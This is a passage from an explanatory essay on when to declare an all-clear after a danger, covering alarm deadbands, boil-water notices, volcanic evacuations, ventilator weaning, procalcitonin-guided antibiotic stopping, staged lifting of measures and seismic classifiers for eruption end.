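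Two widely used documents, the International Society of Automation's standard ISA-18.2 and EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users, cover these settings. According to Musa's *Why should I use an alarm deadband*, ISA-18.2 requires control systems to offer deadbands. EEMUA 191 recommends deadbands of 5 percent of the measuring range for flow, 2 percent for level and pressure, and 1 percent for temperature. Dunn and Sands, who co-chair the ISA committee responsible for the standard, write that a five-second off-delay greatly reduces chattering and that a 60-second off-delay turns a burst of alarms into one.

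Adnan, Izadi and Chen, in *Computing Detection Delays in Industrial Alarm Systems*, calculate how much such settings delay the start of an alarm. Similar reasoning gives the delay in clearing one. Suppose the readings are independent, and 90 percent are within the limit when the machine is healthy and 20 percent when it is faulty.

| Normal readings required in a row | Average readings until the alarm clears after a repair | Average readings until it clears by mistake during a fault |
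|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 155 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 3,905 |

Requiring five normal readings instead of one makes a mistaken all-clear almost 800 times rarer but delays a correct one by about six readings. The benefit is smaller if the fault comes and goes in long spells.

Engineers can also delay the start of an alarm. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) reports that waiting 15 seconds after a patient's blood oxygen crosses the limit would cut false alarms by 60 percent. Delays therefore bias a system towards staying in the alarm state only if the signal must persist longer to end the alarm than to start it.

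For governments, the main reason to keep the two thresholds apart is that switching is expensive. Suppose *L* is 19 times *c*, and starting the measures costs an additional *c* each time. For a single decision, starting them is then worthwhile only if the probability of danger is above 10 percent, because a false alarm wastes the starting cost too. Lifting them is worthwhile only below 4.8 percent, because a false all-clear means paying to start them again. Between those values, the best choice is to leave the measures as they are, whether on or off.

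*Using random testing to manage a safe exit from the COVID-19 lockdown* (2020) models a policy in which the government tightens its measures when the growth of infections rises above an upper threshold and relaxes them when it falls below a lower one. The government acts only when it has a set level of confidence that growth has crossed a threshold. In the model, a change in the rules can have anywhere from half to twice the intended effect, so with a single threshold, a relaxation that overshot could force the government to tighten again almost at once.

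### Boil-water notices

Authorities can often issue a boil-water notice when they only suspect that bacteria have entered a town's water supply. The California State Water Resources Control Board's *Unsafe Water Notification Guidance* (2023) covers any "known or potential risk" of contamination that immediately threatens public health, and Michigan's environment department, EGLE, allows an advisory for known or suspected contamination.

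Before a water system can lift a boil water notice, the N.H. Admin. Code requires it to take at least two consecutive sets of samples, at least 24 hours apart, and find no contamination in either. Two samples from the same hour could both miss bacteria that enter the pipes only at certain times. Vermont DEC's *Boil Water Notice Procedure* (2024) also calls for samples over two days, but allows a single day if the system continuously adds disinfectant and can measure it throughout the pipes. Disinfectant measurements provide separate evidence of safety, so less sampling is needed.

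Onset rules are not always looser than all-clear rules. The Florida Department of Health's *Boil Water Notice Guidance* requires a notice when confirmatory samples contain *E. coli* or other signs of faecal contamination, so in that case the authorities test before raising the alarm as well as before giving the all-clear.

The two-day rule prevents a town from lifting its notice on Monday and reissuing it on Tuesday. Residents have to boil water that may already be safe for at least another day, but that is a minor burden compared with an outbreak of disease. The end of the notice applies only to the public supply. Contaminated water may remain in household pipes, so the State of Connecticut's *Boil Water Notice Concluded* tells residents to flush their plumbing before drinking.

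### The costs of staying too long

The argument for caution is strongest when a false all-clear would lead to a second crisis and a second round of measures. In the model in *Optimal Control in Pandemics* (2020), lifting a lockdown too early causes flare-ups, which then require more lockdowns. *L* should include the harm from those lockdowns as well as from the illness. The physicists who built the model warn against applying its conclusions directly to the real world, and economists would be needed to measure what a lockdown costs. A high *L* lowers the threshold, but waiting longer still does harm, which is easy to underestimate because it is spread over many people and days.

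The 1976 evacuation of part of the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe shows how large the direct cost can be. According to *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)* (Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues, 2015), about 70,000 people left their homes near the volcano La Soufrière for four to six months. Nobody died in the eruption, but the estimated cost was 60 percent of the island's annual GDP. If the cost was roughly proportional to time, each month cost 10 to 15 percent of annual GDP.

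The evacuation may still have been justified. A later analysis of the evidence available at the end of August 1976 put the probability of a magmatic eruption, in which fresh molten rock reaches the surface, at about 40 percent, four times the Vesuvius threshold. Explosions also continued after many residents had returned, so the authorities did not wait for complete quiet. The case is better evidence of the cost of each additional month of evacuation than of when the authorities should have declared the all-clear.

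Protective measures that last a long time also keep people from meeting ordinary needs, and some will take risks to meet them. *Livelihoods, Wellbeing and the Risk to Life During Volcanic Eruptions* (2019) examines eruptions between 1986 and 2015 that directly killed at least five people. According to the abstract, 63 percent of the deaths came after the first week of activity, and more than 44 percent of those later deaths were associated with people returning to a known danger zone. Interviews in Ecuador, Montserrat and St Vincent showed that evacuees return to protect their property and livelihoods, and because conditions in the shelters can be hard to bear.

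An official who assumes that an evacuation order keeps everyone safe until it is lifted will overestimate the benefit of extending it. But the people who died had returned while the volcano was still dangerous, so an earlier all-clear would not necessarily have saved them. Better shelters, or escorted visits to feed livestock, might have prevented more of the deaths.

People may also stop heeding an alarm that stays on too long. Dunn and Sands write that *stale* alarms, which have been active for more than 24 hours, make operators less responsive, as chattering ones do. They mention reports of some that had been on for 13 years. In one survey, about 30 percent of stale alarms were on equipment that was not running because nobody needed it. An off-delay so short that the alarm chatters can thus cause the same problem as an alarm that never clears. The ISA's definition of a nuisance alarm,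 which Naghoosi (2011) quotes in *Alarm Limits, Deadbands and Chattering*, includes alarms that do not return to normal after the operator has responded correctly.

This claim rests on industry experience, since Dunn and Sands give no measurements of how operators respond. The evidence from the public is also indirect. Chenet, Grancher and Redon (2014), in *Main issues of an evacuation in case of volcanic crisis*, report that the Guadeloupe evacuation left a "bitter memory" among residents, and Komorowski and colleagues describe a lasting distrust of science. But scientists also quarrelled in public during the crisis, partly over a mistaken report of fresh volcanic glass, so the length of the evacuation is only one possible cause.

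### Cheap, costly and irreversible measures

Because *c* differs between measures, a single threshold will be wrong for most of them. Keeping a telephone hotline open costs little. If wrongly closing it would do 999 times as much harm as keeping it open needlessly, it should stay open until the probability of danger is below 0.1 percent. If the ratio for an evacuation is only 9, residents should go home once the probability falls below 10 percent, while the hotline is still running. Marzocchi and Woo make the corresponding point about the onset, when cheap preparations such as putting emergency services on alert are worthwhile long before an evacuation is.

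The threshold can also differ between groups of people. In the Vesuvius calculation, it is 10 percent if evacuation would save the lives of one resident in ten, but 5 percent if it would save two in ten. Marzocchi and Woo therefore suggest evacuating frail people earlier than others. By the same reasoning, frail people should return later. A farmer whose animals will die without care has a higher *c* than an office worker who can work from a relative's house, which is a reason to let the farmer return sooner.

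The cost of staying often rises with time. A family may have savings for one month but not for six, and a shop may close for good before the measures end. If *L* starts at 19 times *c*, and *c* then doubles, the threshold rises from 5 to 9.5 percent. An official who keeps the original threshold is then more cautious than the costs justify, even if the danger has not changed.

Lifting a measure can also be hard to undo. If a health ministry dismantles a field hospital and its staff go home, reopening it may take weeks, during which people die. The harm from that delay raises *L* and lowers the threshold. A rule the authorities can reimpose overnight, such as a ban on large gatherings, is safer to lift early, provided someone is still watching closely enough to notice if lifting it was a mistake. These differences are one reason to lift measures in stages.

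## Lifting measures in stages to test whether the danger has passed

Lifting measures one at a time limits the harm if the danger persists. It can also provide evidence that waiting can't, because emergency measures often suppress the signs of the danger. For example, a patient on a ventilator may have normal oxygen levels only because of the ventilator. Doctors have to reduce the machine's support and monitor the patient to find out whether the patient can breathe alone.

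### Silence while the measures are in force

Suppose that emergency measures suppress an ongoing danger enough that the monitor signals it on only 2 percent of days, and that the monitor still gives a false signal on 1 percent of days once the danger has passed. Each quiet day then multiplies the odds that the danger has passed by 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01. It would take about 295 quiet days in a row to raise those odds 20-fold.

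The real wait would probably be much longer. Even if the danger is over, the chance of 295 days without a mistaken signal is only 5 percent. Each mistaken signal halves the odds of safety, cancelling the gain from 68 quiet days. With these setbacks, the evidence takes about 960 days on average to reach a factor of 20.

If the official lifts some of the measures, and an ongoing danger would then produce signals on 20 percent of days, about 14 quiet days are enough, as in the earlier example with the same detection probability. The table shows how the wait depends on how much the measures suppress signals.

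| Days with a signal if the danger is ongoing | Quiet days in a row needed for a factor of 20 | Average wait if the danger is over, with mistaken signals |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | No number is enough | No wait is enough |
| 2% | 295 | 960 days |
| 5% | 73 | 121 days |
| 10% | 31 | 42 days |
| 20% | 14 | 17 days |

In the first row, the measures work so well that the monitor gives the same readings whether or not the danger is still present, so the absence of an alarm is no evidence that it has passed.

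The official has to estimate how many signals an ongoing danger would produce after measures are lifted. The rate recorded before the measures began is a starting point, but it may be too high if the danger has weakened without disappearing. In that case, the test has to run for more than 14 days.

### How avoidance prevents learning

People who avoid something they believe to be harmful face the same problem. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called it the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and would never sit on one again, even a cold one. They proposed that aversion to risk and change can result from how people learn, though it is usually attributed to character or culture.

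In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell analyses a mathematical model of a learner who repeats what seems good and avoids what seems bad. Trying an option again corrects an overestimate, but an underestimate persists because the learner avoids the option. Suppose that many people try an option whose results average zero, with a standard deviation of one. Half get a below-average result the first time, −0.8 on average, and never return. If the others continue until they learn the true average, the mean belief across the group is −0.4, although each person's belief matches what that person saw. Denrell shows that a bias remains even if learners try the option less often instead of avoiding it completely.

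Lovibond, Mitchell and colleagues (2009), in *Safety behaviours preserve threat beliefs*, taught volunteers to expect an electric shock after certain neutral stimuli and to prevent it by pressing a button. They then presented one of these stimuli repeatedly without any shock, letting one group press the button but not the control group. Afterwards, both groups saw the stimulus with no button available. The control group had largely stopped expecting a shock, but the other group still rated a shock as likely, and their skin still showed a strong stress response. This group could attribute the earlier absence of shocks to the button.

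*Do safety behaviors preserve threat expectancy?* (2018) reports that other experiments on such safety behaviours have given inconsistent results. It compared behaviour that ruled out the threat with behaviour that only reduced it. In both of its experiments, behaviour that ruled out the threat prevented people from learning that the threat had gone, as in the first row of the table. Precautions that take little effort may also continue out of habit, since Vervliet and Indekeu (2015), in *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans*, found that such avoidance can persist after the fear has faded.

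These experiments are only a partial guide for officials. The volunteers' fear was mistaken because the shocks had stopped, as the researchers knew. Officials don't know whether the danger has stopped, and their measures may be all that is preventing another disaster. They therefore have reason to lift the measures in a controlled way, with staff ready to reimpose them.

### The spontaneous breathing trial

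Intensive care doctors run this kind of test every day. Before removing a patient's breathing tube, they usually carry out a *spontaneous breathing trial*, in which the patient breathes with little or no help for 30 minutes to two hours. One method is to connect the tube to a *T-piece*, which supplies oxygen but doesn't push air into the lungs. Another is *pressure support*, in which the ventilator gives each breath a slight push.

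The criteria for stopping are numerical. In *Electromyographic respiratory muscle analysis in the spontaneous breathing trial*, which follows Brazilian recommendations, a patient passes by completing 30 minutes without any of these signs:

- more than 35 breaths a minute
- blood oxygen saturation below 90 percent
- a heart rate above 140 beats a minute
- systolic blood pressure above 180 or below 90 mmHg
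- visibly laboured breathing

In a large observational study described in *Liberation from Mechanical Ventilation in Acute Hypoxemic Respiratory Failure* (2026), about 18 percent of patients failed their first trial. Patients who fail go back on full support and may try again later. Among those who pass and have the tube removed, 10 to 15 percent need it back, according to Thille and Hernández (2025) in *How should spontaneous breathing trials be performed*. The share can exceed 20 percent among patients who are over 65, have heart or lung disease, or have spent a long time on the ventilator. Mortality is particularly high among patients who need the tube again, so staff keep watching after its removal. Researchers commonly count a return to the ventilator within 48 hours as a failure, and some count one within seven days.

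A harder test can delay the all-clear without making it safer. *Comparative effectiveness of alternative spontaneous breathing trial techniques* (2024) combined 40 randomised trials with 6,716 patients. Patients tested with pressure support were 8 percent more likely to pass than those given the harder test, a T-piece, and 6 percent more likely to come off the ventilator successfully. *Spontaneous Breathing Trial Techniques for Extubating Adults and Children* (2024), which also covered 6,716 patients, found no increase in the risk of needing the breathing tube again. The T-piece apparently held back some patients who could have managed. The advantage of pressure support may be smaller for high-risk patients. In a trial of 969 of them, it did not significantly increase their days off the ventilator.

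Routine testing also seems to save time. Weaning takes about 40 percent of patients' time on ventilators. *Spontaneous Breathing Trial Techniques* cites a randomised trial and a systematic review suggesting that a fixed protocol shortens both weaning and the stay in intensive care. Both assessed whole protocols, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from the breathing trial.

### Stopping antibiotics when procalcitonin falls

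Antibiotics can also hide whether the danger has passed. A patient with *sepsis*, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may improve because the bacteria are gone or because the drugs are holding them back. Guidelines recommend 7 to 10 days of treatment, but doctors can shorten this by measuring *procalcitonin*, a substance in the blood that rises during bacterial infections and falls as they clear.

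In *Stop Antibiotics on guidance of Procalcitonin Study (SAPS)*, a Dutch trial, doctors received a daily procalcitonin reading and advice to consider stopping antibiotics once the level fell below 20 percent of its peak or below 0.5 nanograms per millilitre, though they were free to ignore the advice. Measurements continued until the patient left intensive care or until the third day after the last antibiotic. This follow-up matters because a low reading during treatment doesn't show that the infection will stay away without the drugs.

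The trials consistently show less antibiotic use, as two reviews with many trials in common report.

| | Rafiq and colleagues | Alharthi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trials included | Procalcitonin used only for stopping | Procalcitonin used for starting, stopping or both |
| Change in antibiotic treatment | 2.0 days shorter | 1.5 days shorter |
| Risk of death relative to usual care (95% interval) | 0.95 (0.83–1.07) | 0.99 (0.92–1.06) |
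| Risk of the infection returning relative to usual care (95% interval) | 1.27 (0.96–1.68) | 1.35 (0.98–1.85) |

The reviews are Rafiq, Shi and colleagues (2026), *Clinical effectiveness of procalcitonin‐ or C‐reactive protein‐guided antibiotic discontinuation protocols*, and Alharthi, Abdu and colleagues (2026), *Procalcitonin-guided antibiotic therapy in ICU patients with sepsis*.

Neither review found a clear effect on deaths, though some individual trials have had better results. *Biomarkers to guide sepsis management* (2025) describes a Greek trial of 256 patients in which 15 percent of the procalcitonin group died within 28 days, compared with 28 percent of the others. Chance probably explains much of this difference, because the pooled results should show an effect if stopping antibiotics early saved that many lives.

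The increase in returning infections could be due to chance, but it is also what one would expect if doctors sometimes stopped antibiotics too soon. Rafiq and colleagues estimate eight more recurrences per 1,000 patients, with a range of one fewer to 20 more. The same 1,000 patients would have about 2,000 fewer days of antibiotics in total. On these estimates, the policy is worthwhile if one recurrence does less harm than 250 days of treatment, or less than 100 days if there are 20 more recurrences.

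Most of the trials had a high risk of bias in measuring treatment length, because doctors knew which patients were in which group. Dark, Hossain, McAuley and colleagues (2025), in *Biomarker-guided antibiotic duration for hospitalized patients with suspected sepsis*, avoided this by concealing the groups in a British trial of 2,760 adults. They found a smaller benefit. Treatment averaged 9.8 days with procalcitonin and 10.7 without, according to *A Practical Guide to the Roles of Procalcitonin Measurement*. Within 28 days, 20.9 percent of patients in the procalcitonin group had died, compared with 19.4 percent in the other group. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 5.4 percentage points, and the 95 percent confidence interval reached 5.3, so the method narrowly met their standard for safety.

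Rafiq and colleagues found that doctors shortened treatment less in sicker patients, with the reduction shrinking by about half a day for each extra point on a standard scale of organ failure. They suggest that doctors may be less willing to follow the rule when a patient looks very ill. Compliance is poor outside trials. In *Impact of Complying with a Procalcitonin-Guided Stopping Rule* (2025), doctors at one unit followed the rule in 54 percent of cases. Patients received a median of five days of antibiotics when doctors followed the rule and seven when they didn't, though the first group may have been recovering faster anyway.

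### Planning the steps

To learn whether the danger has passed, officials should lift a measure that suppresses the signals they monitor. Reopening schools helps show whether an epidemic would return, while closing a telephone hotline only saves money. The government can also close schools again within a day. The best measure to lift first is usually a burdensome one that staff can quickly reimpose, provided that a relapse would do limited harm before anyone noticed. Monitoring should end last, because if a government ends free testing on the day it reopens schools, recorded cases may fall while infections rise.

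Lifting one measure at a time shows which one was holding the danger back. If that would take too long, officials can lift several in one district and compare it with districts that keep them. Each step has to be large enough that an ongoing danger would produce signals fairly often. In the table above, a step that lets the danger produce signals on only 5 percent of days needs 73 quiet days, five times as many as a step that raises the figure to 20 percent. Leaving some protection in place can still help people accept the test. *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* (2024) mentions evidence that anxious patients are more willing to accept exposure therapy if they can keep some of their safety behaviours.

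The count of quiet days should start only once a relapse could show up in the records. If new infections take ten days to appear, the records from the first ten days after schools reopen reflect infections that happened while they were closed, so a test that requires 14 quiet days takes 24 days.

Officials should also decide beforehand what would make them reverse the step. Reversing after a single signal catches most ongoing dangers but causes many needless reversals. The table uses the earlier example, in which signals occur on 20 percent of days if the danger is ongoing and on 1 percent if it is over.

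| Days observed | Signals that trigger a reversal | Chance of missing an ongoing danger | Chance of a needless reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 4% | 13% |
| 14 | 2 | 20% | 1% |
| 21 | 2 | 6% | 2% |

A third week of observation lets the official ignore a single signal without missing many more real relapses. But it also gives a relapse more time to grow, so it is worthwhile only when the danger builds slowly.

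Every reversal needs a date for the next attempt. Without one, a district that reversed by mistake won't find out that it was safe, which is an example of the hot stove effect. If 1,000 districts that are already safe each run the 14-day test and reverse after one signal, about 131 will reimpose their measures by mistake. Those districts will keep the measures indefinitely if they never try again, but if they all repeat the test, only about 17 will fail a second time.

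Monitoring should continue after the all-clear for at least as long as the danger could take to return by its slowest known route. That means days for a patient taken off a ventilator but months for Ebola, as Liberia learned after its declaration in May 2015. Days without signs of danger are also more informative after the all-clear than before it, because no measures remain to suppress those signs. A government that disbands its surveillance team on the day of the all-clear therefore loses its best evidence on whether the declaration was right.

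### When the test itself causes the relapse

Critics can argue that lifting measures as a test may bring back a danger that was fading. A breathing trial tires weak muscles. Stopping antibiotics a day early may allow the surviving bacteria to multiply. Reopening schools may revive an epidemic that another month of closure would have ended.

The breathing trial is risky enough that researchers have looked for a remedy. According to *One-hour positive pressure ventilation after a successful spontaneous breathing trial* (2025), a small randomised trial suggested that patients who rest on the ventilator for an hour after passing are less likely to fail once the tube is out. A similar trial found no significant effect overall, though patients who had spent more than three days on the ventilator may have benefited. The evidence doesn't settle whether the test does harm, but an hour's rest is an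 easy precaution.

Whether the objection holds depends on what would happen to the danger if the measures stayed. Some dangers don't weaken while the measures are in place. Waiting doesn't repair a broken levee behind a wall of sandbags, and the relapse will come whenever someone removes them, so it is better to find out with engineers standing by. Other dangers keep shrinking as long as the measures last, and testing early could then cause a relapse that waiting might have prevented.

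An epidemic might have 100 new infections per generation, with each infected person infecting 0.8 others under the measures. If a partial lifting raises that number to 1.3 and officials take three generations to notice, there will be about 220 infections per generation by then. After they reimpose the measures, getting back to 100 takes between three and four more generations, so the failed test delays progress by more than six generations. If officials had waited until there were only five infections per generation, the delay would have been the same, but the test would have caused a twentieth as many infections. The benefit of waiting is limited, however, because a resurgence takes longer to detect when there are few cases.

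Testing is the wrong choice when a relapse would do severe harm before anyone could reverse the step, or when the danger is shrinking so quickly that a short wait would make the test much safer. It is also pointless when the measures don't affect the signals. Evacuating people has no effect on a volcano, for example, so officials learn nothing about whether it will erupt by sending people home. They must then rely on instruments and knowledge of similar eruptions.

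### El Chichón, 1982

El Chichón, a volcano in southern Mexico with no previously recorded eruptions, exploded late on 28 March 1982. Falling ash collapsed roofs and killed a number of people, and many villagers fled. Only smaller explosions followed over the next five days. In *El Chichón's "surprise" eruption in 1982*, Tilling (2009) describes how the authorities came to treat this lull as the end of the eruption.

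The army at first let villagers return by day to tend their crops and animals, but told them to leave by nightfall. On 1 April, when officials were considering wider evacuations, the chief scientist from the state electricity company urged them not to act too fast. On 2 April, he told the general in charge, Félix Galván López, that the volcano had passed its active point, and the general let people go home. The two deadliest eruptions followed, on the evening of 3 April and early the next morning. Flows of hot gas and rock destroyed nine villages, and about 2,000 people died.

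There was already evidence that the eruption was continuing. In *The 1982 eruption of El Chichón volcano, Mexico*, De la Cruz-Reyna and Martin Del Pozzo (2009), who were there with a team of university seismologists, write that even a quick look at the team's recordings showed this. The ground had been almost still for a few hours on 30 March, but strong tremors resumed that morning. The university team was not part of the meetings where the electricity company's scientists advised the general. The two researchers wrote their account 27 years later, knowing how the eruption had ended, but detailed analyses of the recordings confirm the tremors.

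Past eruptions also gave little reason to take five quieter days as a sign that the danger had passed. In a 1981 compilation, most large eruptions had lasted much longer than a week. Tilling cites a later compilation of more than 3,000 eruptions, with a median duration of seven weeks.

The authorities also had no way to reverse their decision in time. De la Cruz-Reyna and Martin Del Pozzo were 11 kilometres from the crater on 3 April and saw a glowing flow heading towards them about 20 minutes after the eruption began. The army officer in their town tried for a long time to radio his headquarters but failed, apparently because of static electricity in the ash cloud. Cars going both ways had jammed the ash-covered roads during the lull. In Francisco León, about five kilometres from the crater, an order to leave would have come too late even if the radios had worked.

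The earlier rule allowing only daytime visits might have saved many lives, since one eruption came at 7.35 in the evening and the other at about 5.20 in the morning. That would have been partly luck, because the volcano could have erupted at noon. It is unclear how many of the dead had gone home because of the general's decision, since some people had never left and the records of the evacuation are poor. On the night of 3 April, officials decided to evacuate every village and the town of Pichucalco, which they had decided the day before not to evacuate.

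## Building a classifier that recognises the end

At El Chichón, the seismograms showed that the eruption was continuing, but the team that recorded them was not present when the general took advice. A *classifier*, a program that sorts observations into categories, could have processed those recordings every day and shown that the ground was still behaving as it does in an eruption. Its designers would have had to define the end of an eruption, label past examples of it, and decide which measurements to use, how one day's result should affect the next, and what to report.

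In an early direct test of the idea, *Understanding the timing of eruption end using a machine learning approach*, Manley, Pyle and colleagues (2020) trained four classifiers on seismic data from two volcanoes. For the main eruption at each volcano, the classifiers dated the start to the recorded month but placed the end roughly two to four months later than recorded. It is hard to tell how much of that gap comes from the classifiers and how much from the records.

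### Choosing the target

Volcanologists do not agree on how to define the end of an eruption. One common definition is the *90-day rule*, under which an eruption is over once the volcano has shown no visible sign of erupting for 90 days. The Smithsonian Institution, which keeps a worldwide catalogue of eruptions, applies a version of this rule. Its *Current Eruptions* (2020) defines a "continuing" eruption as one with at least intermittent activity and no break of three months or more. Other definitions are specific to one volcano. At Piton de la Fournaise, on the island of Réunion, volcanologists define eruptions solely by rises and falls in seismic tremor.

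Under the 90-day rule, an eruption's recorded end is close to the last day of visible activity, but nobody can declare it until 90 days later. At Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia, observers saw ash on 11 July 2013, and the catalogue dates the end of the eruption to 12 July. A classifier trained to reproduce the catalogue's date would have to recognise on 12 July that the eruption had ended, which people following the rule could not have established before October.

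The rule also describes an episode of activity rather than the danger. At Shinmoedake, a peak in southern Japan, the last eruption before 2020 was in June 2018. Earthquakes beneath it increased in November 2019, and the authorities lowered the alert to its lowest level only in December 2020, when the earthquakes had been declining for about two months. In the catalogue, Stromboli's current eruption began in 1934, so people who live nearby have to decide when to go outside while it is still going on.

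For an all-clear, it may be better to define the target as a statement about the future, such as "no explosion will throw ash on the villages in the next 90 days". Anyone can check this later from a record of explosions, without having to agree on an end date. If ash falls on day 60 of a lull, every earlier day of the lull should be labelled "not over", however quiet it was. This target works less well when emergency measures hold the danger back, because 90 quiet days may be due to the measures.

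### Testing four classifiers on two volcanoes

Manley and colleagues used data from Nevado del Ruiz and from Telica, a restless volcano in Nicaragua that has small eruptions every few years. For each day, they computed 36 measurements for Ruiz and 45 for Telica, mostly from a single seismic station at each volcano. These included the number, strength and dominant frequencies of small earthquakes.

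The four classifiers separate eruptive from non-eruptive days in different ways. Logistic regression uses a weighted sum of the measurements. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. A support vector machine finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups, and a Gaussian process classifier estimates a probability for each day along with its uncertainty. The researchers left the weeks or months around each recorded start and end out of the training data, so the classifiers had to locate the transitions without training on those periods.

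| | Ruiz, first eruption | Telica |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded start | 22 February 2012 | 7 March 2011 |
| Inferred start, all four classifiers | February 2012 | March 2011 |
| Recorded end | 12 July 2013 | 14 June 2011 |
| Inferred end, three classifiers | November 2013 | August 2011 |
| Inferred end, logistic regression | December 2013 | October 2011 |

The paper's abstract gives the delay as two to four months, but its detailed results for Ruiz give four to five. Manley and colleagues treat the later dates from logistic regression as a failure of the model, which probably happened because the relationship between the measurements and the volcano's state is too complicated for a weighted sum.

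Ruiz also had a brief second eruption, recorded from 15 December 2014 to 7 January 2015, which did not follow this pattern. The support vector machine classified the volcano as eruptive from July 2014 to February 2015, starting about five months before the recorded start and ending about a month after the recorded end. The recorded start may be wrong, because observers had already reported ash in July and November. The data also stop in February, so the machine could not have placed the end much later.

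The late ends may be real, because earthquakes reflect processes several kilometres underground that can continue after the ash has stopped. At Ruiz, the extra months included a spike of about 1,000 earthquakes in a day and ended with new emissions in November. The paper describes these emissions as ash in one passage and as gas and steam in another, but only ash would show that the volcano was still erupting.

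Manley and colleagues also point out that a delay of two to four months agrees with the 90-day rule. This is weaker support than it seems, because the rule specifies how long to wait before declaring an eruption over and doesn't imply that the eruption continues for 90 days after the last ash.

The classifiers also had an easier task at the start than at the end. At Telica, the last non-eruptive training day before the eruption was 8 January 2011 and the first eruptive one was 28 March, so a classifier that reproduced its training labels could have placed the start only within those 11 weeks. The gap between the last eruptive training day and the next non-eruptive one was 15 months, which left far more room for error about the end. At Ruiz, the gap was about six months for the start, and for the end it lasted until the data stopped 22 months later.

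The accuracy figures don't help much. The paper reports the Gaussian process classifier's accuracy at Telica as 87.9 percent in the text but 90.5 percent in the table of results, which lists 87.9 for the support vector machine. A program that classified every day as non-eruptive would have been right about 91 percent of the time, because the recorded eruption covers only about 100 of the 1,063 days with data. At Ruiz, the same program would have scored about 77 percent, better than two of the four classifiers.

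Manley and colleagues did not aim for the highest accuracy, because they measured accuracy against recorded end dates that they distrusted. A classifier that correctly found a later end would have scored lower. But they had no trustworthy dates to compare with, so the main evidence for the inferred end dates is how well they fit scattered reports of ash, gas and noise.

### Labelling an end that nobody saw

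When Manley and colleagues wrote, 59 percent of the 10,415 eruptions in the Smithsonian's catalogue had no end date. The catalogue's compilers attributed the gaps to eruptions ending gradually, which makes it hard to choose a day.

Even the recorded end date of an eruption depends on who was watching. In *For 25 Years, the Smithsonian's Global Volcanism Program Has Kept Weekly Tabs*, Sennert (2025) describes compiling weekly summaries from observatories, civil protection agencies, universities, news reports and social media. A remote volcano may therefore remain active after the last report of activity. Even at Mount St. Helens in the United States, which was closely monitored, bad weather hid the crater throughout December 2007, and scientists could not confirm until January 2008 that lava had stopped emerging.

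Manley and colleagues tested the labels by training two more support vector machines on data from Ruiz, one with data from before and after the recorded start and the other with data from before and after the recorded end. The first worked about as well as the original. The second did not classify any day as eruptive until July 2012, although observers had seen signs of eruption since February, and it completely missed the second eruption, in late 2014. They concluded that the recorded end date was not a reliable label.

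That is a plausible explanation, but the two machines also differed in their eruptive examples. The first had about 13 months of them, beginning with the recorded start. The second had about six and a half months, all from the last part of the eruption. It may have failed to recognise the early months because they looked different from the late ones, so it could have failed even with a perfect end date. A better test would keep the eruptive examples the same and vary only the end date, to see which date gives the best results on a different eruption.

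Designers can avoid relying on a single date by labelling the end as an interval. At Mount St. Helens, the interval would run from the last confirmed movement of lava to the clear view in January. Training then considers every possible end date *t* in the interval:

probability of the data = sum over *t* of [chance that the crisis ended on *t*] × [probability of the observations up to *t* in a crisis] × [probability of the observations after *t* in normal times]

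The days in the interval still contribute to training, but no one has to label each one in advance as before or after the end. An eruption without an end date can also contribute if the date of its last known activity is available, because it must have lasted at least until then.

Some researchers discard the uncertain period. *Co-activation of interictal epileptiform discharges localizes seizure onset zone*, a study of brain activity between epileptic seizures, excluded the ten minutes before and after each seizure. That is sensible for its purpose, but it would remove the minutes that matter most for a classifier of endings.

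Hospital records give exact discharge times, but these may not show when a patient recovered. *Operation-aware Multimodal Clinical Decision Support System for ICU Discharge Risk Assessment* (2026) describes discharge from intensive care as a scheduling decision made with a limited number of beds. A patient who leaves on Tuesday may have been well enough on Sunday but had to wait for a bed on the ward. Another may leave too early because someone sicker needs the bed. A classifier trained on discharge times would therefore partly learn how crowded the hospital was. A better label would be what happened next, such as whether the patient had to return within a set number of days. The time an engineer closes the ticket for a computer outage is a similarly poor label, because the engineer may close it hours after the service recovers or before the fault comes back.

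### Keeping the silence in the data

Manley and colleagues left out every day with no detected earthquakes, because such a day has no average strength or dominant frequency to calculate. This discards the quiet days most relevant to the end of an eruption. They considered the loss acceptable because they omitted few days and the classification was the same before and after each gap. At Ruiz, however, the classifiers used only 2,302 of about 2,900 days, so about a fifth were missing.

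Most of the missing days at Ruiz before the eruption were due to a lack of earthquakes, but a gap in the middle of the eruption was due to a failed instrument. Leaving out both kinds of day makes a quiet volcano look the same in the data as a broken seismometer.

Designers can easily keep the quiet days, because zero is a valid earthquake count and they can mark the average strength as "not applicable" instead of deleting the whole day. They can add the time since the last earthquake, which grows during a lull and is otherwise unavailable to a classifier that processes one day at a time. They also need to include the condition of the monitoring equipment, such as the share of the day for which each station sent data and the result of its last test. *Physics-Aware Machine Learning for Seismic and Volcanic Signal Interpretation* (2026) recommends explicit monitoring of data quality, because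 background noise and the volcano itself change over time and a classifier trained on one period may fail in another.

A classifier needs more than the daily count of earthquakes. At Telica, the count ranged from 0 to 500 in both eruptive and non-eruptive periods. The dominant frequencies were among the five most useful measurements for both volcanoes, while the daily count was rarely in the top ten. An official who watched only the count might have seen a lull even though the character of the earthquakes had not changed.

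In 2021, several of the same researchers applied classifiers to the 2006 eruption of Augustine, a volcano in Alaska. Combining data on earthquakes, gas emissions and ground movement worked better than using any single type. A version that used only seismic data often failed to recognise the main eruption, because explosions had disabled seismic stations near the summit and fewer earthquakes were recorded. It had no input showing whether the stations were working, so it could not distinguish disabled stations from a drop in earthquakes.

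The gas data had the opposite effect. Aircraft measured the emissions, typically about once a week during the unrest but much less often at other times. One version kept using the last measurement until a new one arrived. It gave a later end because emissions were falling, so an old measurement was usually too high. Another version estimated emissions between measurements from the ones before and after. It gave an earlier end, but nobody could have used it during the eruption because it needed measurements that had not yet been taken. Including the age of each measurement would at least let a classifier give less weight to an old one.

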